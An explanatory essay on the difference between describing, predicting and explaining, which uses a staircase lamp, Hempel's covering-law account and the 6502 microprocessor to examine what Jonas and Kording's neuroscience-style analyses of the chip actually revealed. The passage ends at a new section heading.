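# Describing, predicting and explaining: what it means to understand a microprocessor or a brain

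## What is the difference between describing, predicting and explaining a system?

A description of a system sets out what it does, and a prediction states what it will do in a case nobody has looked at yet. An explanation shows why the system behaves as it does, usually by identifying the causes or parts that produce the behaviour. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bird guidebook, whose entry on a species can be accurate but explain nothing about how the species develops or behaves.

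The distinction matters most for systems too complicated to understand at a glance. Neuroscientists record from living brains and fit models to the recordings, but they disagree about how much those models explain. A microprocessor, the chip that carries out a computer's instructions, is a useful comparison because engineers designed it and know how it works, from individual transistors (tiny electrical switches) up to the program. Researchers can therefore study the chip with the methods of neuroscience and check their results against what is already known.

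A phenomenon is the behaviour of a system that someone wants to describe, predict or explain. The philosopher Carl Hempel observed in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that a request to explain the northern lights has no clear meaning until the questioner specifies a feature of them, such as their link with the sunspot cycle. In *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience* (2023), Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues define a model as a structure together with an interpretation that ties it to a phenomenon. One of their examples is an equation for the voltage V across the membrane of a nerve cell that is not signalling, τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest. The further V is from its resting value, V_rest, the faster it moves back, and the time constant τ sets the pace. Interpreting V as a voltage makes the equation a model of a cell, since the same equation could also describe the temperature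 of a cooling cup of coffee.

Nerve cells, or neurons, are the signalling cells of the brain. A neuron that receives enough input produces a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along the cell's output fibre. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the spike makes the next cell either more or less likely to spike. Researchers can study such a system by observation, recording what it does without interfering, as when they record a rat's neurons while it runs a maze. They can also study it by intervention, changing one part to see what else changes, as when they silence some of those neurons to find out whether the rat still reaches the food.

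### A lamp with two switches

A staircase lamp with one switch at the bottom and another at the top can show how description, prediction and explanation differ. Each switch has two positions, so there are four combinations.

| Bottom switch | Top switch | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| down | down | off |
| down | up | on |
| up | down | on |
| up | up | off |

The table is a descriptive model because it summarizes what the lamp does without describing what is behind the plaster. Anyone who knows the switch positions can also use it to predict whether the lamp will be on.

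Prediction requires more than description when the record has gaps. Suppose a new tenant has seen every combination of switch positions except bottom up and top down. She could conclude that flipping either switch always changes whether the lamp is lit, or that the lamp lights only when the bottom switch is down and the top one is up. Both rules fit everything she has seen, but they predict different results for the missing combination, and only the first is right. Scientists judge a predictive model by cases like this that they didn't use to build it.

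To explain how the switches control the lamp, somebody has to open the wall and look at the wiring. The live wire from the mains runs to the bottom switch, which connects it to wire A when the switch is up and to wire B when the switch is down. Both wires run to the top switch, which connects the lamp to A when the switch is down and to B when the switch is up. Current flows only if the two switches select the same wire. Flipping either switch therefore closes or breaks the circuit, which is why it always changes the lamp.

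If wire A is cut, the table can't be used to predict when the lamp will light, because it has no entry for wires. Someone who knows the wiring can work out that only B can carry current, so the lamp lights only when the bottom switch is down and the top one is up. This is the tenant's rule, which was wrong before the cut. Swapping the two wires where they enter the top switch reverses every row of the table. If a stray piece of metal joins A to B, the lamp stays lit whatever the positions of the switches.

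An electrician could also have produced the original table by running a separate wire from each switch to a small controller that lights the lamp whenever the two positions differ. Watching residents use the switches, even for years, would not distinguish the two circuits, but cutting a wire might. If the controller treats a dead wire as a switch in the down position, then after the wire from the bottom switch is cut, the lamp follows the top switch alone. No single cut to wire A or wire B in the first circuit would have that effect.

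### The covering-law account

The lamp example suggests that explaining takes more than predicting. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) denied this in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, which set out the most influential modern theory of explanation. They began with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column first drops a little, because the heat reaches the glass tube first and the glass expands, giving the mercury more room. The column then rises fast, because once the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands much more than the glass did. This explanation combines particular facts (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together these entail that the column will fall and then rise.

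Hempel and Oppenheim took this as the pattern for all causal explanation. Write C₁ … C_k for the statements of particular conditions, L₁ … L_r for the laws, and E for the sentence that describes the phenomenon. An explanation is then an argument from the Cs and Ls to E that meets four requirements:

1. E follows logically from the premises.
2. The premises include general laws, and the deduction needs them.
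3. Experiment or observation could in principle test the premises.
4. The premises are true.

They considered requiring only that the premises be well confirmed, but rejected the idea. Under that weaker standard, an account based on a later refuted theory would have been a correct explanation until the theory was refuted, whereas we ordinarily say that it never was one. The pattern applies to laws as well as events. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explain Galileo's law of falling bodies because it follows from them, given the mass and radius of the earth.

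This is the covering-law account, also known as the deductive-nomological model. It depends on what counts as a law, which Hempel admitted he could not fully define. He contrasted "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" with "all members of this school board are bald". Both may be true, but we can infer from the first that a gas nobody heated would have expanded if heated, whereas we can't infer from the second that someone else would be bald if they joined the board. The lack of a full definition is a problem for the life sciences, because many of their best generalizations have exceptions. One example is Mendel's rule that each of a parent's two versions of a gene has an equal chance of entering a sperm or egg cell, and philosophers still disagree about whether to call it a law.

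If explanations have this form, so do predictions. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that the two differ only in what people know and when they know it. We explain E when we know it has occurred and then find the laws and conditions from which it follows, and we predict E when we derive it from those laws and conditions beforehand. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. On this view, an explanation that could not have served as a prediction is incomplete. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete in this way, since most people could not have foreseen the accident from the burst tyre alone. Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) also applied the covering-law model to both explanation and prediction.

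By 1965 Hempel had divided the thesis into two claims and still defended only one, that every adequate explanation is a potential prediction. He argued that an answer to "why did this happen?" must give us reason to expect that it would. Michael Scriven had offered paresis, a brain disease caused only by syphilis, as a counterexample. A patient's earlier syphilis seems to explain the paresis, but few people with syphilis develop it, so no doctor would have predicted it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the disease, any more than buying a ticket explains winning the Irish sweepstakes. That reply persuades only those who already think an explanation must make its outcome likely. Wesley Salmon later dropped this requirement and proposed that an explanation should cite whatever changes the probability of an event, even if the probability stays low.

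The claim that every adequate prediction is a potential explanation fared worse, and Hempel called it open to question. Measurements on metals may give excellent grounds for expecting electrical resistance to rise with temperature, without explaining why it does. He also took an example from Galileo, one of whose characters says that gunners had long known a cannon shoots furthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, but that understanding why is worth far more than knowing the fact. Galileo's theory explains why. In modern notation, and ignoring air resistance, the range is v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the speed at the muzzle, θ the elevation and g the acceleration of gravity, and sin(2θ) is greatest at 45 degrees. The theory also predicts that two shots that miss 45 degrees by the same amount, one above and one below, have equal ranges, which Galileo thought nobody had observed.

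### The flagpole, the barometer and the tides

On Hempel's account, the experimenters with their metals lacked a law. Examples that became famous in the 1960s show that a law is not enough. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of his history of the subject, credits the best known to Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow has length s = h/tan θ. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is at 30 degrees, the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and the deduction explains its length. But the equation can be rearranged as h = s tan θ, so we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's angle and the same law of optics. The premises are true, the law is indispensable and the logic is sound, so this deduction also meets all four requirements. Yet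 hardly anyone would accept that the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole.

A barometer raises a different difficulty. Suppose a storm always follows a sharp fall in its reading. Then the reading and this law together entail the storm, so they can be used to predict it. They do not explain it, because the reading and the storm are both effects of the state of the atmosphere. Requiring the conditions to come before the event would not solve this problem, since the barometer falls before the storm comes. That rule would exclude another of Salmon's cases, in which someone deduces an eclipse from the later positions of the sun, earth and moon. Hempel considered the rule and declined it.

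The tides are a historical example of prediction without explanation. Long before Newton, sailors knew how high and low water follow the position and phase of the moon, and they could have stated this as a covering-law argument. Salmon remarks that if they thought they had an explanation at all, it was probably that God had put the moon there as a sign for mariners. Newton later supplied the causal connection between the moon and the tides.

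Salmon's diagnosis is that these deductions leave out causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the reverse. The same diagnosis fits his example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. His not becoming pregnant follows logically from "no man who takes these pills becomes pregnant", but the pills have nothing to do with it. Defenders of the covering-law account found this diagnosis less helpful because they had hoped to define causation in terms of laws, and adding causes as a separate requirement would assume the notion they wanted to analyse. One response keeps the idea that an explanation shows an event to be lawful and expected, and adds a condition to fix the direction of explanation. A more radical response gives up that idea.

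Intervening on a system shows what causes what. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens its shadow, but when the shadow lengthens as the sun sinks, the pole's height doesn't change. Pumping air out of a sealed chamber containing the barometer lowers the reading without causing a storm. James Woodward built a theory of causation on tests of this kind.

We can know that one thing causes another without knowing how. The table for the stair lamp contains causal information, because moving a switch changes the lamp. We can use it to explain why the light just went on (somebody flipped the top switch), but not why either switch can change the lamp. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes that a randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery and leave its mechanism of action unknown. A mechanism consists of parts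 whose activities and organization together produce a phenomenon. In the lamp, the mechanism is the switches, the two wires and the way they connect.

### What, how and why in neuroscience

Neuroscientists draw similar distinctions. In the preface to their textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2001), Dayan and Abbott sort models by the question they address. Descriptive models summarize large amounts of data on *what* neurons and circuits do, and "their primary purpose is to describe phenomena not to explain them". Mechanistic models address *how* nervous systems operate, based on known anatomy, physiology and circuitry. Interpretive models use principles of computation and information to address *why* nervous systems work as they do, meaning what purpose their workings serve. Dayan and Abbott also warn against assuming that a more detailed model is a better one.

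Levenstein and colleagues took up this division, with the label "normative" in place of "interpretive", and worked it out on the place cells of the hippocampus, a region of the brain involved in memory and navigation. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. An equation that relates the cell's firing to the animal's position is a descriptive model. A mechanistic model shows how signals from other regions, connections within the hippocampus and processes inside the cell combine to produce that firing. A normative model starts from the animal's need to keep track of where it is, and asks how well the cells serve it. (For the stair lamp, the normative answer is that nobody should have to climb in the dark.)

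In the preprint of the same paper, Levenstein and colleagues (2020) use research on vision to illustrate all three questions. Researchers first found that many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to a small patch of stripes with a particular position, tilt and spacing. A mechanistic model then derived this preference from the way inputs converge from the thalamus, a relay between eye and cortex whose cells respond to spots of light or dark. Later work showed that striped patches are the best way to represent a visual scene under constraints such as using few spikes.

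An answer to "why" of this sort assumes that something, such as evolution or learning, has pushed the system towards its goal. When that assumption fails, the failure can be informative. Rats in foraging experiments stayed at feeding sites longer than they should have to maximize food. Redish and his colleagues could make this behaviour optimal again by assuming a hidden penalty for leaving, and their later experiments linked that penalty to something like regret. Almost any behaviour can be made to look optimal if one is free to choose the hidden penalties, so the evidence from the later experiments matters more than the improved fit.

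Whether a model describes, predicts or explains depends on how it is used, so the same equations can fall into different categories. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the spike consists of four coupled differential equations for a neuron's voltage and for how readily its membrane lets charged particles through. Levenstein and colleagues treat it as a mechanistic model of how spikes arise, but Hodgkin and Huxley presented it as "an empirical description" of changes in the membrane. Judging whether a model explains therefore requires first specifying which phenomenon it is meant to explain.

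The two accounts differ on whether a description can be an explanation. Levenstein and colleagues write of "descriptive explanations", because telling someone that a puzzling train of spikes comes from a place cell solves a problem for that person. Dayan and Abbott don't call descriptions explanations, and their usage is safer, because if a good summary counts as an explanation, it is hard to say what the gunners lacked.

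Prediction has no question word of its own in this scheme, and models of every kind can make predictions. A descriptive model predicts well as long as conditions stay close to those in which researchers collected the data. A mechanistic model that has the parts right also predicts what happens when someone tampers with them, as knowing the wiring made it possible to predict the effect of the cut wire.

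Describing, predicting and explaining are things a model does, while understanding is a state of a person. Hempel linked explanation closely to understanding, holding that an explanation lets us understand an event by showing that we should have expected it. But a person can have an explanation without understanding what it explains. For example, a tenant who finds the wiring diagram of the stair lamp but cannot read it has the explanation, yet understands the lamp no better than before.

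## Through which levels do engineers understand a microprocessor?

The stair lamp has so few parts that one person can follow all of them at once. A microprocessor has thousands, so engineers describe it at several levels. They explain a large unit by showing how a few smaller units work together, then explain the smaller units in the same way until they reach individual transistors.

The MOS Technology 6502, which went on sale in 1975, is small enough to understand down to its individual transistors. The Apple I computer contained one, and Atari's home video game console contained the 6507, a nearly identical chip in a cheaper package. Ken Shirriff's *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) reports that the 6502 has 4,528 transistors, compared with more than 2.5 billion on a large processor in 2013. Shirriff shows that a patient reader can work out the chip's circuits one at a time, even though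 they look very tangled in a photograph.

### From transistors to logic gates

A transistor on the 6502 has three terminals, and the voltage on one controls whether current can flow between the other two. Most of the transistors (3,510) are switches that close when the controlling voltage is high and open when it is low. The other 1,018 are pull-ups. Each pull-up weakly connects a wire to the chip's 5-volt supply, so the wire stays at a high voltage unless a closed switch connects it to ground (0 volts).

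Engineers treat a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output depends in a fixed way on its inputs. The simplest is an inverter, which has a pull-up on its output wire and one switch between that wire and ground. An input of 1 closes the switch and brings the output down to 0, while an input of 0 leaves the output at 1. A NAND gate, short for "not and", has two switches in a row. Both must close before the output drops, so the output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. A NOR gate has the two switches side by side, so either one can bring the output down, and the output is 1 only when both inputs are 0.

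Addition needs one more function, exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The stair lamp computes XOR, if "up" and "on" count as 1. A chip can compute XOR with the gates just described, because A XOR B is 1 exactly when A NAND B is 1 and A NOR B is 0.

### From gates to an adder

Adding binary numbers works like adding decimal numbers on paper, column by column from the right, except that the columns are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each holds a single 0 or 1, a bit. A one-bit adder, or full adder, handles one column. As Shirriff explains in *Reverse-engineering the 8086's Arithmetic/Logic Unit from die photos* (2020), it takes one bit from each number and a carry from the column before. Writing A and B for the two bits, its outputs are:

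- sum = A xor B xor carry-in
- carry-out = 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1, and otherwise 0

The sum bit is therefore 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Both formulas follow from the requirement that A + B + carry-in = 2 × carry-out + sum, since a carry counts for twice as much as a bit in the column it came from. For example, three 1s add up to 3, which gives a sum bit of 1 and a carry of 1.

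Eight one-bit adders in a row, each passing its carry to the next, add two bytes (groups of eight bits). This byte-wide adder is the core of the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the processor that calculates. Here is how it adds 15 (00001111) and 1 (00000001):

| Column | Worth | A | B | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
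| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 7 | 32 to 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two 1s in the first column produce a carry, which passes through the next three columns and turns each of their 1s into a 0. It stops in column 4, where both bits are 0 and the carry becomes the sum bit. The result is 00010000, or 16.

The eight one-bit adders can differ internally. The patent *Integrated circuit microprocessor with parallel binary adder having on-the-fly correction* describes a byte-wide adder that uses one arrangement of gates in columns 0, 2, 4 and 6 and another in the odd columns. The even columns take their carry in inverted form, with 0 meaning a carry and 1 meaning none. Both arrangements obey the two formulas above once you account for the inversion, so someone who wants to know what the adder does with 15 and 1 can ignore the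 difference.

### Registers, instructions and programs

An adder loses its result as soon as its inputs change. To keep a number, the processor needs a register, a row of cells that each store one bit. Two inverters can store a bit if the output of each is the input of the other, because the first turns a 1 into a 0, and the second turns that 0 back into a 1 and returns it to the first. The 6502's main register for arithmetic is called the accumulator. It has a few other registers, including the program counter, which holds the memory address of the next byte of the program. It also has single-bit flags, which record facts about a result. If the processor adds 1 to 255, for instance, the adder carries a 1 out of its highest bit, leaving 0 in the accumulator and a 1 in the carry flag.

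The processor runs a program, which is a list of bytes in memory, by repeating a cycle. It fetches the byte at the address in the program counter. This byte, the opcode, specifies an operation. A decoder compares the opcode with about 130 fixed patterns, and each match switches on control signals that open paths between registers, memory and the arithmetic logic unit. Data then flows along those paths, which executes the instruction. According to MOS Technology's *MCS6500 Microcomputer System Hardware Manual* (1976), every instruction starts when the processor fetches its opcode and lasts until it fetches the next one.

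The bytes 169, 15, 24, 105, 1 are a program that adds 15 and 1. Opcode 169 loads the byte after it, 15, into the accumulator. Opcode 24 clears the carry flag, and opcode 105 adds the byte after it, 1, and the carry flag to the accumulator. Without the 24, a carry left over from earlier arithmetic could make the answer 17. The addition takes two clock cycles, or two millionths of a second at the chip's usual speed of one million cycles per second.

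Programmers usually think about these bytes in terms of what they represent. In a game, 15 might be the horizontal position of a character, so adding 1 moves the character a step to the right. Other instructions test a flag, and its value determines where the program continues. This lets a game do one thing when the character reaches a wall and another when it doesn't.

We can therefore describe the same event in several ways. In terms of voltages, a series of transistors open and close, and then the wires for the four lowest bits of the accumulator go from high to low and the wire for the fifth goes from low to high. In terms of instructions, the processor carries out a single "add 1". A programmer can rely on the second description without knowing any of the voltages.

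### Why the higher descriptions are reliable

No two wires on a chip ever have exactly the same voltage, and interference from neighbouring wires makes each wire's voltage fluctuate. This rarely affects the arithmetic because the limits for a gate's output are stricter than the limits for its input. The MOS data sheet (1985) for the 6500 family specifies that an external pin putting out a 0 has at most 0.4 volts on it, and that a pin receiving a signal accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Noise can therefore add 0.4 volts to a 0 between chips without changing how the receiving chip reads it. Engineers call this gap the noise margin. Gates inside the chip have different limits but work on the same principle.

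The margin also keeps small errors from adding up. If ten amplifiers in a row are each meant to copy the voltage they receive, but each adds 0.1 volts of error, the last output is wrong by 1 volt. If the same error affects each connection in a chain of gates that meet the data sheet's limits, a 0 leaves one gate at no more than 0.4 volts and reaches the next at no more than 0.5 volts. That still counts as a 0, so the next gate produces a new output within the limits and doesn't pass the error on.

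Timing also needs a safeguard, because signals take time to pass through gates. Suppose, in an idealized version of the adder, that every carry starts at 0 and moves one column at a time. The output for 15 + 1 then goes through 14, 12, 8 and 0 before settling at 16, and a circuit that read it too early would get a wrong number. A clock prevents this by controlling when registers take in new values. *6502 Signal Description* specifies that the chip requires two clock signals that are never high at the same time. Switches driven by one signal can let values into a circuit while switches driven by the other hold back the results. As long as each clock phase lasts longer than signals take to travel the slowest path through the gates, the intermediate values never reach a register.

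Robert Cushman, an editor at the electronics magazine *EDN*, tested how much variation the chip could tolerate when it was new. In *2-1/2-generation µP's* (1975), he describes wiring up a sample with long, untidy leads that picked up a good deal of noise from the clock, yet the chip ran without malfunctioning. It also worked on supplies from nearly 4 volts to over 6, and at clock speeds from under 100,000 to over 2 million cycles per second. One of his test programs happened to take the program counter from 65,535 back to 0, which sends a carry through all sixteen of its bits. A member of the chip's design team said this was the hardest case for timing. Cushman tested only at room temperature and warned that his results were not conclusive, but a programmer using that sample could have ignored large changes in voltage and speed.

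### When the higher descriptions fail

Heat slows transistors. If a hot chip's clock runs too fast for its gates, a register may store a value before the carry has finished moving. In the idealized adder, reading the sum one step too early gives 0 for 15 + 1. The definition of the add instruction does not explain that answer, and a programmer will find no mistake in the program.

Cushman found a milder timing fault on his test bench. When the 6502 sent out data, the slow circuits he had built around it sometimes responded so late that he could not be sure the data was still on the wires. He fixed this by adding a small capacitance to the data wires, which kept the signals there a little longer. Here too, both the fault and the repair were below the level of the program.

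Another kind of failure comes from undocumented instructions. A byte has 256 possible values, but MOS Technology defined only 151 of them as opcodes. The decoder responds to the other 105 anyway, because its patterns ignore some of the bits. Opcode 175, for example, matches both the pattern for loading the accumulator and the pattern for loading the X register, so it loads the same number into both. This instruction isn't in the programming manual, but anyone who knows the decoder's patterns can work out what it does.

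Opcode 139, or 8B in hexadecimal, is harder. NESdev's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* explains that it connects the accumulator's output and input to the same set of wires, so the register is read and written at once. The designers never intended this. The result is usually close to a bit-by-bit AND of the accumulator, the X register and the byte after the opcode, where a bit is 1 only if it is 1 in all three. If those values are 255, 255 and 0, the result should be 0. One chip in an Atari computer produced 70 when cold, then 102, then 110 after it had warmed up. Other chips behaved differently, and the NESdev page calls what exactly happens "an analogue problem, not a digital one". Visual6502's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes* points out that no deterministic simulator could be accurate for instructions like this, because the results vary from one chip to another.

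### Newell's account of computer levels

The computer scientist Allen Newell offered a general account of these levels in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), an address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that appeared as a journal article in 1982. He gave each level four ingredients: a medium that the system processes, components that process it, laws of composition for assembling components into systems, and laws of behaviour that determine what a system does from what its components do and how they are arranged. At the bottom is the device level, whose medium is electrons. Above it are the circuit level, with currents and voltages, and the logic level, with bits. Newell divided the logic level in two, with individual gates in the lower part and registers in the upper, "register-transfer" part. The program level comes next. Applied to the 6502, the register-transfer and program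 levels look like this:

| Ingredient | Register-transfer level | Program level |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Bytes and other groups of bits | Symbols, such as a character's position |
| Components | Registers, the adder | Memories, operations such as "add" |
| Laws of composition | Paths that carry data between registers | Ways for one symbol to refer to another or be linked with it |
| Laws of behaviour | Logical operations on the bits | Execution of instructions in sequence |

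Newell held that any level can be defined either in its own terms, as a programming manual defines "add" without mentioning gates, or in terms of the level below, as an arrangement of registers and an adder. He regarded neither definition as more fundamental, but both have to exist and agree. The first kind of definition lets people specialize, so a programmer doesn't need to know about circuits, or a circuit designer about the games that will run on the chip.

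Newell insisted that computer levels are a feature of the physical world and "not just a point of view", because leaving out detail is not enough to produce one. We can describe any physical object by its mass and ignore everything else about it, but most electronic circuits have no description in terms of bits. In a radio's amplifier, for example, small changes in the input voltage are meant to change the output, so treating the voltages as 0s and 1s would discard the signal. A circuit has a logic level only if somebody has built it so that differences within each range of voltages don't matter.

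He also called the levels approximations. Errors at a lower level spread upwards and produce behaviour that the higher level cannot explain, as in the overheated adder. The levels also describe only the computer, not its surroundings. Newell's example was that an aeroplane with a computer on board cannot, as a whole, be described in terms of registers.

The behaviour of opcode 139 supports Newell's view that levels are real. Opcode 105 has a reliable description as an instruction, but opcode 139 on the same chip may not have one, regardless of who describes them. His argument is weaker about the boundaries between components. In Shirriff's account of the circuit that detects arithmetic overflow, the logic diagram shows an AND gate feeding a NOR gate. On the chip, four transistors do the work of both, and no wire carries the AND gate's output. The circuit computes the function in the diagram,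 but the AND gate exists only as a step in the engineer's reasoning.

### What the engineer knows

Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to this chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They began by describing what a satisfying understanding of it would include. Their account follows an instruction from memory through the decoder to the registers and the arithmetic logic unit, then breaks the adder down into gates and the gates into transistors. Most computer science students learn this account. It largely ignores individual transistors, much as a neuroscientist might discuss the hippocampus without discussing each of its cells.

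This knowledge includes names for the modules. Calling a group of transistors "the adder" distinguishes a unit whose parts work together from the thousands of transistors around it. An engineer also knows how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding test for this kind of knowledge, which is whether a description of a part is accurate enough for someone to replace the part with an artificial one. The two formulas for the one-bit adder pass this test, since any circuit that obeys them could replace the adder if it is fast enough and uses compatible voltages.

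The engineer must also be able to translate between levels. Shirriff's overflow circuit is a good example because he follows it from arithmetic down to silicon. Programs that need negative numbers use the highest bit of a byte as a sign, so a byte can represent −128 to 127. Adding 80 and 80 gives 10100000, which is 160 if the byte has no sign but −96 if it has one. The processor has to flag the second reading as an error. Two positive numbers overflow when a carry enters the sign column, and two negative numbers overflow when none does. If A₇ and B₇ are the sign bits and C₆ is the carry into their column, the overflow flag must be:

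V = (not A₇ and not B₇ and C₆) or (A₇ and B₇ and not C₆)

For 80 + 80, both sign bits are 0 and C₆ is 1, so V is 1. The arithmetic logic unit already produces A₇ NAND B₇ and A₇ NOR B₇ for other purposes, so the designers needed only seven more transistors to compute the inverse of V. Shirriff then locates all of these transistors on the chip, so a reader can tell what a particular strip of silicon contributes to signed arithmetic.

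Translating downwards also helps engineers find faults. Suppose a chip correctly adds 7 and 1 but gives 0 for 15 + 1 and 16 for 31 + 1. An engineer who knows the adder can infer that the carry from column 3 never reaches column 4, and can check the wire between them. The netlist, the complete list of the chip's transistors and their connections, includes that wire, but without names for the modules it does not identify the wire as a carry. A simulator can use the netlist to predict that 15 + 1 will give 0 if the wire is broken, even if the person running it does not know which transistors make up the adder.

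## What did the methods of neuroscience find in a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording wanted to find out whether the usual ways of analysing brain data would lead someone to the engineer's account of the 6502. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that they turned to a chip because neuroscientists can't judge their methods of analysis without the right data, and can't tell which data are right without methods they trust. They got the idea of trying the methods on a machine from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether his own field's methods would be enough to fix a broken radio.

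### The chip, the simulation and the games

Jonas and Kording worked with a simulated chip, using a netlist that the Visual6502 project had recovered from photographs. Its members removed the packaging from several chips with hot sulfuric acid and photographed the silicon through microscopes, taking 72 images totalling 342 million pixels. According to the NESdev Wiki page *Photos of MOS 6502D*, they photographed the surface first, then stripped off the upper layers of wiring, photographed what lay underneath and aligned the two pictures. *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how they then traced the shapes in each layer and converted them into a network of wires and transistors. The photographs showed the 3,510 switches but not the layer that marks out the 1,018 pull-ups, so the team inferred the pull-ups from the rest of the circuit. Jonas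 and Kording analysed only the switches.

The project also mapped the chip that produces the picture in Atari's console. A simulation of the two chips together could run real Atari games, and *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* cites this as evidence that the map is very close to correct. The simulator calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

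Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip. They simulated ten seconds of each, enough for more than 250 frames of video. Their simulator ran 1,000 clock cycles per second, about a thousandth of the real chip's speed, so ten seconds of a game took nearly three hours. It also lacked the hardware that reads the joystick. The recordings therefore cover only what each program does as it starts up and runs without a player.

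### Sorting transistors by their connections

A neuroscientist with a connectome, the complete wiring map of a nervous system, might begin by sorting its cells into types. Jonas and Kording's *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015) introduced a method for doing this. The method assumes that each cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the probability of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and the distance between them. It then searches for the assignment of cells to types that makes the observed wiring most probable. Users don't have to specify the number of types in advance. On 950 cells from a mouse's retina, the groups agreed fairly well with anatomists' broad classes, although the method merged many of the finer types.

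They applied the same method to the part of the chip containing the registers X, Y and S. Each transistor has three terminals, so they made six tables of connections, one for every ordered pair of different terminals. One resulting group consisted of clocked transistors, which help the registers keep their bits. Two others consisted mostly of inverters. A fourth controlled the flow of data between the three registers and a set of wires they share.

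All of these groups correspond to something in the circuit. But the chip has only one physical kind of transistor, so the groups reflect how the designers connected the transistors, not physical differences between them. The algorithm also doesn't label the groups. Jonas and Kording used the original schematics to look up what each group does, but nobody has schematics for a brain. A researcher without schematics would have learned that certain transistors have similar connections, and would still have had to work out why.

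In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented this result as a success, because computer architects would recognize the groups. In 2017 they called it "superficially impressive" and far from an understanding of how the processor works. They had first tested whether an algorithm could find types of component from wiring alone, which it could. They later asked whether knowing the types would explain the computation, so the two verdicts are compatible.

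### Disabling one transistor at a time

A lesion is an intervention that disables a part or fixes its state. Neuroscientists use lesions to find out which parts of a brain an animal needs for a task. Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing its controlling input high, which kept it switched on. They then started each game and checked whether it drew its first frame.

| Games that drew no first frame | Number of transistors |
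|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Nearly half the lesions did no harm, nearly half stopped every game, and about one in twenty stopped only one game. The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong, but the error is too small to affect this pattern.

The chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors make up adders, registers and other circuits that any program can use. If the chip were a brain, though, those 186 transistors would be the exciting ones, and Jonas and Kording joke that there may be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

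A fault in the adder can show how a lesion stops one game without damaging anything specific to that game. Adding 15 + 1 requires a carry, worth 16, from column 3 to column 4, but adding 5 + 2 does not. If that carry is stuck at 0, 15 + 1 gives 0, as it does when the carry's wire is broken, but 5 + 2 still gives 7. If the carry is stuck at 1, 15 + 1 is correct, but 5 + 2 gives 23 because 16 is added to the result.

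| Carry from column 3 to column 4 | 5 + 2 | 15 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 7 | 16 |
| Stuck at 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Stuck at 1 | 23 | 16 |

If one game must add 15 and 1 before it can draw anything, and another must add 5 and 2, a carry stuck at 0 would stop only the first game and a carry stuck at 1 would stop only the second. Jonas and Kording's procedure could produce both faults. Forcing on a transistor that connects a wire to ground holds the wire at 0. Forcing on a transistor one gate earlier can keep the first transistor off, which holds the wire at 1. An experimenter could therefore find, for each game, a transistor that stops only that game when forced on, even though both transistors belong to the same small carry circuit, which is not specific to either game.

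The harmless lesions are just as hard to interpret. A transistor may matter only later in a game, or only for instructions that these three programs don't use while starting up. It may also be on nearly all the time, so forcing it on changes very little.

Lesions are more informative when the parts are specialized. In Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with faulty video all have damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the computer needs the card for video, but she has no idea how the card works. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling the whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they don't count that as understanding. In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016), Jonas calls the gap between knowing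 that a broken transistor stops a game and knowing how that transistor helps the chip compute "incredibly vast".

Better control of the program would make the lesion results more informative. If the chip only added numbers chosen by the experimenter, the stuck carry would make every wrong answer off by exactly 16. With the carry stuck at 0, the errors would occur only when the lowest four columns should have produced a carry. Checking only whether a game reaches its first frame hides this pattern, because a game that fails over one wrong sum looks the same as a game that fails for any other reason. In their slides for a 2016 talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording blame the lesion results on using a complex game instead of targeted instructions.

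### Tuning to the brightness of a pixel

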